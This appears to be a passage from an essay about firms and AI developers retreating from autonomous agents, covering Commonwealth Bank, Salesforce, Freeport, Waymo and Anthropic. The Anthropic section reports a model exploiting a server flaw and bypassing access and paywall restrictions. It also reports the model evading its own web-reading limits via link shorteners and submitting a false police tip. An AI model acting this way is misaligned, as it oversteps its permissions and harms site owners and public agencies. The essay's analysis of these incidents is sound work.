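The bank then admitted that calls had risen. Managers were paying overtime and putting team leaders on the phones, according to The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs*, which draws on the *Australian Financial Review*. After weeks of pressure from the Finance Sector Union, the bank told Information Age in August that it had been wrong to declare the jobs redundant. HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs* reports that the 45 employees could stay, move to another job at the bank or leave.

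The rise in calls doesn't prove that the bot failed, since calls might have risen further without it. The bank's mistake was to cut staff before checking whether the queues had got shorter. It reversed the redundancies but did not announce that it would remove the bot. The bot mainly sorted calls, so it had taken over only the first minute or so of each one, and employees were still doing most of the important work.

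### Fewer agents at four large firms

By September 2026, large firms were talking about agents they had dropped as well as agents they had launched. *Agentic AI early adopters have failed, pivoted, and learned these 3 lessons* (Lazzaro, 2026) draws on interviews with executives at four companies that ranked highly for agents in a Fortune survey. It also cites a Deloitte survey in which 74% of leaders expected nearly half of their business processes to be redesigned around agents within four years, and 16% said they were prepared for it.

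Salesforce went from hundreds of internal agents to a few that it expected to bring specific benefits. "We chased too much all at once," said Andy White, who oversees the company's use of its own products. Kyndryl, which runs computer systems for other firms, spent a year counting its agents and then stopped because it learned little from the total. Neither White nor Kim Basile, Kyndryl's chief information officer, knows how many workflows now involve agents.

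Dropping an agent doesn't always mean that an employee takes the work back. If one Salesforce agent summarised meetings and nobody needed the summaries, the company could switch it off without anyone taking over the work. Two agents might also do the same job as twenty. The number of agents is therefore weak evidence of reversal when it falls and of conversion when it rises.

Freeport-McMoRan, a mining company, was choosier from the start because its workflows control machines worth millions of dollars. It looked for work that was frequent, laborious and dependent on data that agents handle well, and is now introducing agents in about ten areas. The most successful agent prepares sales invoices, which are complicated because the price depends on the by-products in each load of material. In six months, Freeport used agents to process about $500 million of invoices for one product line. Bert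 Odinet, its chief information officer, reports significant savings and plans to extend the system to other products.

The $500 million is the value of the invoices, whether or not employees approved them. By the break-even rule, some checking should still be worthwhile. A 1% pricing error on a $200,000 invoice costs $2,000, and a $5 check pays for itself when an error would cost $357. Freeport also can't rely on customers to catch every error, because they may not report being charged too little.

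Adobe, which also builds agents into the products it sells, used them to redesign an internal help desk for more than 30,000 employees. Toni Vanwinkle, who runs employee technology at Adobe, wants to know how much time people saved and what they achieved with it. A help desk is a low-risk place to start because an employee who gets a useless answer will usually ask again, and any harm from mistakes falls on the company itself.

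### Waymo

Driving has had both tools and agents for years. Map software, Karnofsky's example of a tool, proposes a route that the driver can ignore, while a robotaxi drives the route itself. Waymo, now owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, began as a Google project in 2009. It opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix only in 2020, after more than a decade of tests, mostly with a person behind the wheel ready to take over. On the refund scale, Waymo spent those years at level 4.

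By November 2026, Waymo's cars were giving more than half a million rides a week, Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). In Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The company chose the method of comparison, but the mileage is large and a gap that size is hard to explain by the choice of streets alone.

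A Waymo car can still send a question to a remote assistant when its software is uncertain how to proceed, for instance because cones block its planned lane. The assistant looks through the car's cameras and suggests an answer, but the car does the driving and can reject the suggestion. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. One person could not approve the decisions of 43 moving cars, so this arrangement works only because the cars seldom request help.

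On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Three of the cars had entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame (Technopolis News, *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide*, 2026). Another had tried to pass a Highway Patrol vehicle that was slowing traffic (Campbell, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, 2026). Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. The department still judged the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because construction zones have people in them.

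The order covers only California, so the title of the Technopolis News article is misleading. Waymo chose to stop freeway rides elsewhere while it reviewed its cars' performance. It had offered freeway rides in five areas: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Rides on ordinary streets continued everywhere.

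Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the second freeway halt of the year. After similar incidents in May, the California DMV imposed a restriction and Waymo made corrections, but its cars then drove into construction zones again. Waymo can resume commercial freeway rides once it shows that its latest corrections work. Until then, it will keep testing on freeways with trained specialists, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026).

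Waymo's good average injury record did little to protect it here, because that record covers every kind of trip and the order concerned one rare situation that the software repeatedly got wrong. If a human taxi driver ignores a road closure, the police can fine only that driver. But all of Waymo's cars run closely related software, so a regulator who sees three of them make the same mistake has reason to expect it from the rest.

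Even so, the retreat was narrow. Waymo still sells driverless rides, and most passengers can make the same trip more slowly. Until the freeways reopen, some passengers who need to reach an airport quickly will take a taxi with a human driver, which moves that work from an agent back to a person.

### Anthropic's internal tests

Anthropic, which sells agents and argues that people could give them more freedom, has restricted its own. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of unwanted behaviour by Claude:

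- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting round a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token
- using link-shortening services to evade the limits of its own web-reading function.

Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic notified them, briefed the White House and judged the real-world impact minimal. It also considered these cases much less severe than security incidents it had reported in July and September.

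In one case, Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July, one of the pages was a Philadelphia police page, and the model submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide (Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026)). The police system marked it as spam. The police objected to the tip and to the two months Anthropic took to detect and report it.

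The model could submit the form without anyone's approval, which is level 5. Requiring approval before any form submission would probably have stopped the tip while still letting the model read pages freely. Anthropic instead took the broader step of suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations, as *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) also reports.

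That change affects where Claude acts during tests more than how freely it acts. Anthropic can still let it run unattended on copies of websites, where a false tip reaches nobody, although some mistakes may show up only on the real sites. Customers kept their web access. Two months earlier, Anthropic had made automatic review the default in Claude Code on several plans, so it was requiring less human approval in a product at about the time it was discovering what Claude had done in its tests.

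### What made some reversals quick

| Case | Typical cost of an error | How easily errors come to light | Who bears the loss first | Speed of reversal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Klarna | A poor answer or a wasted hour | Slowly, as service gets worse | Customers | About 15 months from launch to rehiring |
| Salesforce support | A customer's problem stays unsolved | Partly, when customers complain or ask for a person | Customers | More rules, but no return of the staff |
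| Commonwealth Bank | A longer wait on the phone | Quickly, from the length of the queue | Callers and the remaining staff | Under a month from the announcement |
| Freeport-McMoRan | Possibly thousands of dollars per invoice | By recalculating the price | Freeport or its customer | None |
| Waymo | Possibly a life | Quickly, on public roads | Road workers and other road users | Days from the order to the national pause |
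| Anthropic's tests | Small in the known cases | Poorly, unless someone searches the records | Owners of the websites | Under three months from the false tip |

The harm an error caused explains only part of this. The false tip did little damage but still contributed to a company-wide ban, while worse service at Klarna affected far more people and took over a year to lead to a change. Reversals came fastest where outsiders could see the problem and had some power over the company. A union could count the overtime at Commonwealth Bank, and a regulator could take away Waymo's permission to use the freeway. Klarna customers who got bad answers could only complain or shop elsewhere.

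The difficulty of taking work back also matters. Anthropic had to change the access given to its tests. Commonwealth Bank had to cancel redundancies within a few weeks, when it could still offer the same people their old jobs. Klarna had let staff leave for more than a year before it decided it wanted more people, so it had to recruit. Salesforce would have to hire thousands to rebuild its old support team, so it has a strong reason to repair the agent instead.

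A firm may therefore keep an agent that it would not choose again. Suppose the lamp shop saves $24,000 a month with an agent, then finds that the agent's mistakes cost $30,000 a month. The shop is losing $6,000 a month, but hiring and training a new team would cost $100,000, which would take almost 17 months to recover. The manager might reasonably wait for a better model. If the shop had kept its experienced staff on other work for the first few months, it could have switched back in a week.

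### Which stories reach the public

These companies are a poor sample. Klarna's claims helped it present itself to investors before its share sale, and Salesforce sells the agent that it credits with its savings. Reversals make good news stories because readers enjoy seeing a boast fail. Shops that hand their refunds to an agent, or take them back, without announcing it don't appear in either kind of story.

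Differences in publicity can badly distort how common reversals appear. Suppose 1,000 firms hand customer service to agents, 900 are satisfied and 100 bring people back. If the press covers 2% of the successes and 30% of the reversals, readers will hear about 18 successes and 30 reversals. More than 60% of the stories will be about reversals, although only 10% of the firms reversed. If companies' own announcements outnumber press reports, reversals will instead look rarer than they are. Nobody knows the real proportions well enough to correct for either distortion.

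The cases are more useful for showing what a reversal involves. None of the customer-service companies went back to using AI only to assist employees who send every reply. This partly supports Gwern's view that setbacks delay the shift to agents without undoing it, but a firm that tried an agent for a month and then returned to its chat assistant would be much less likely to make the news.

Driving is the easiest of these fields for outsiders to check, because California requires companies that test or run driverless cars to report collisions. No similar rule requires shops to report incorrect refunds issued by their AI agents.
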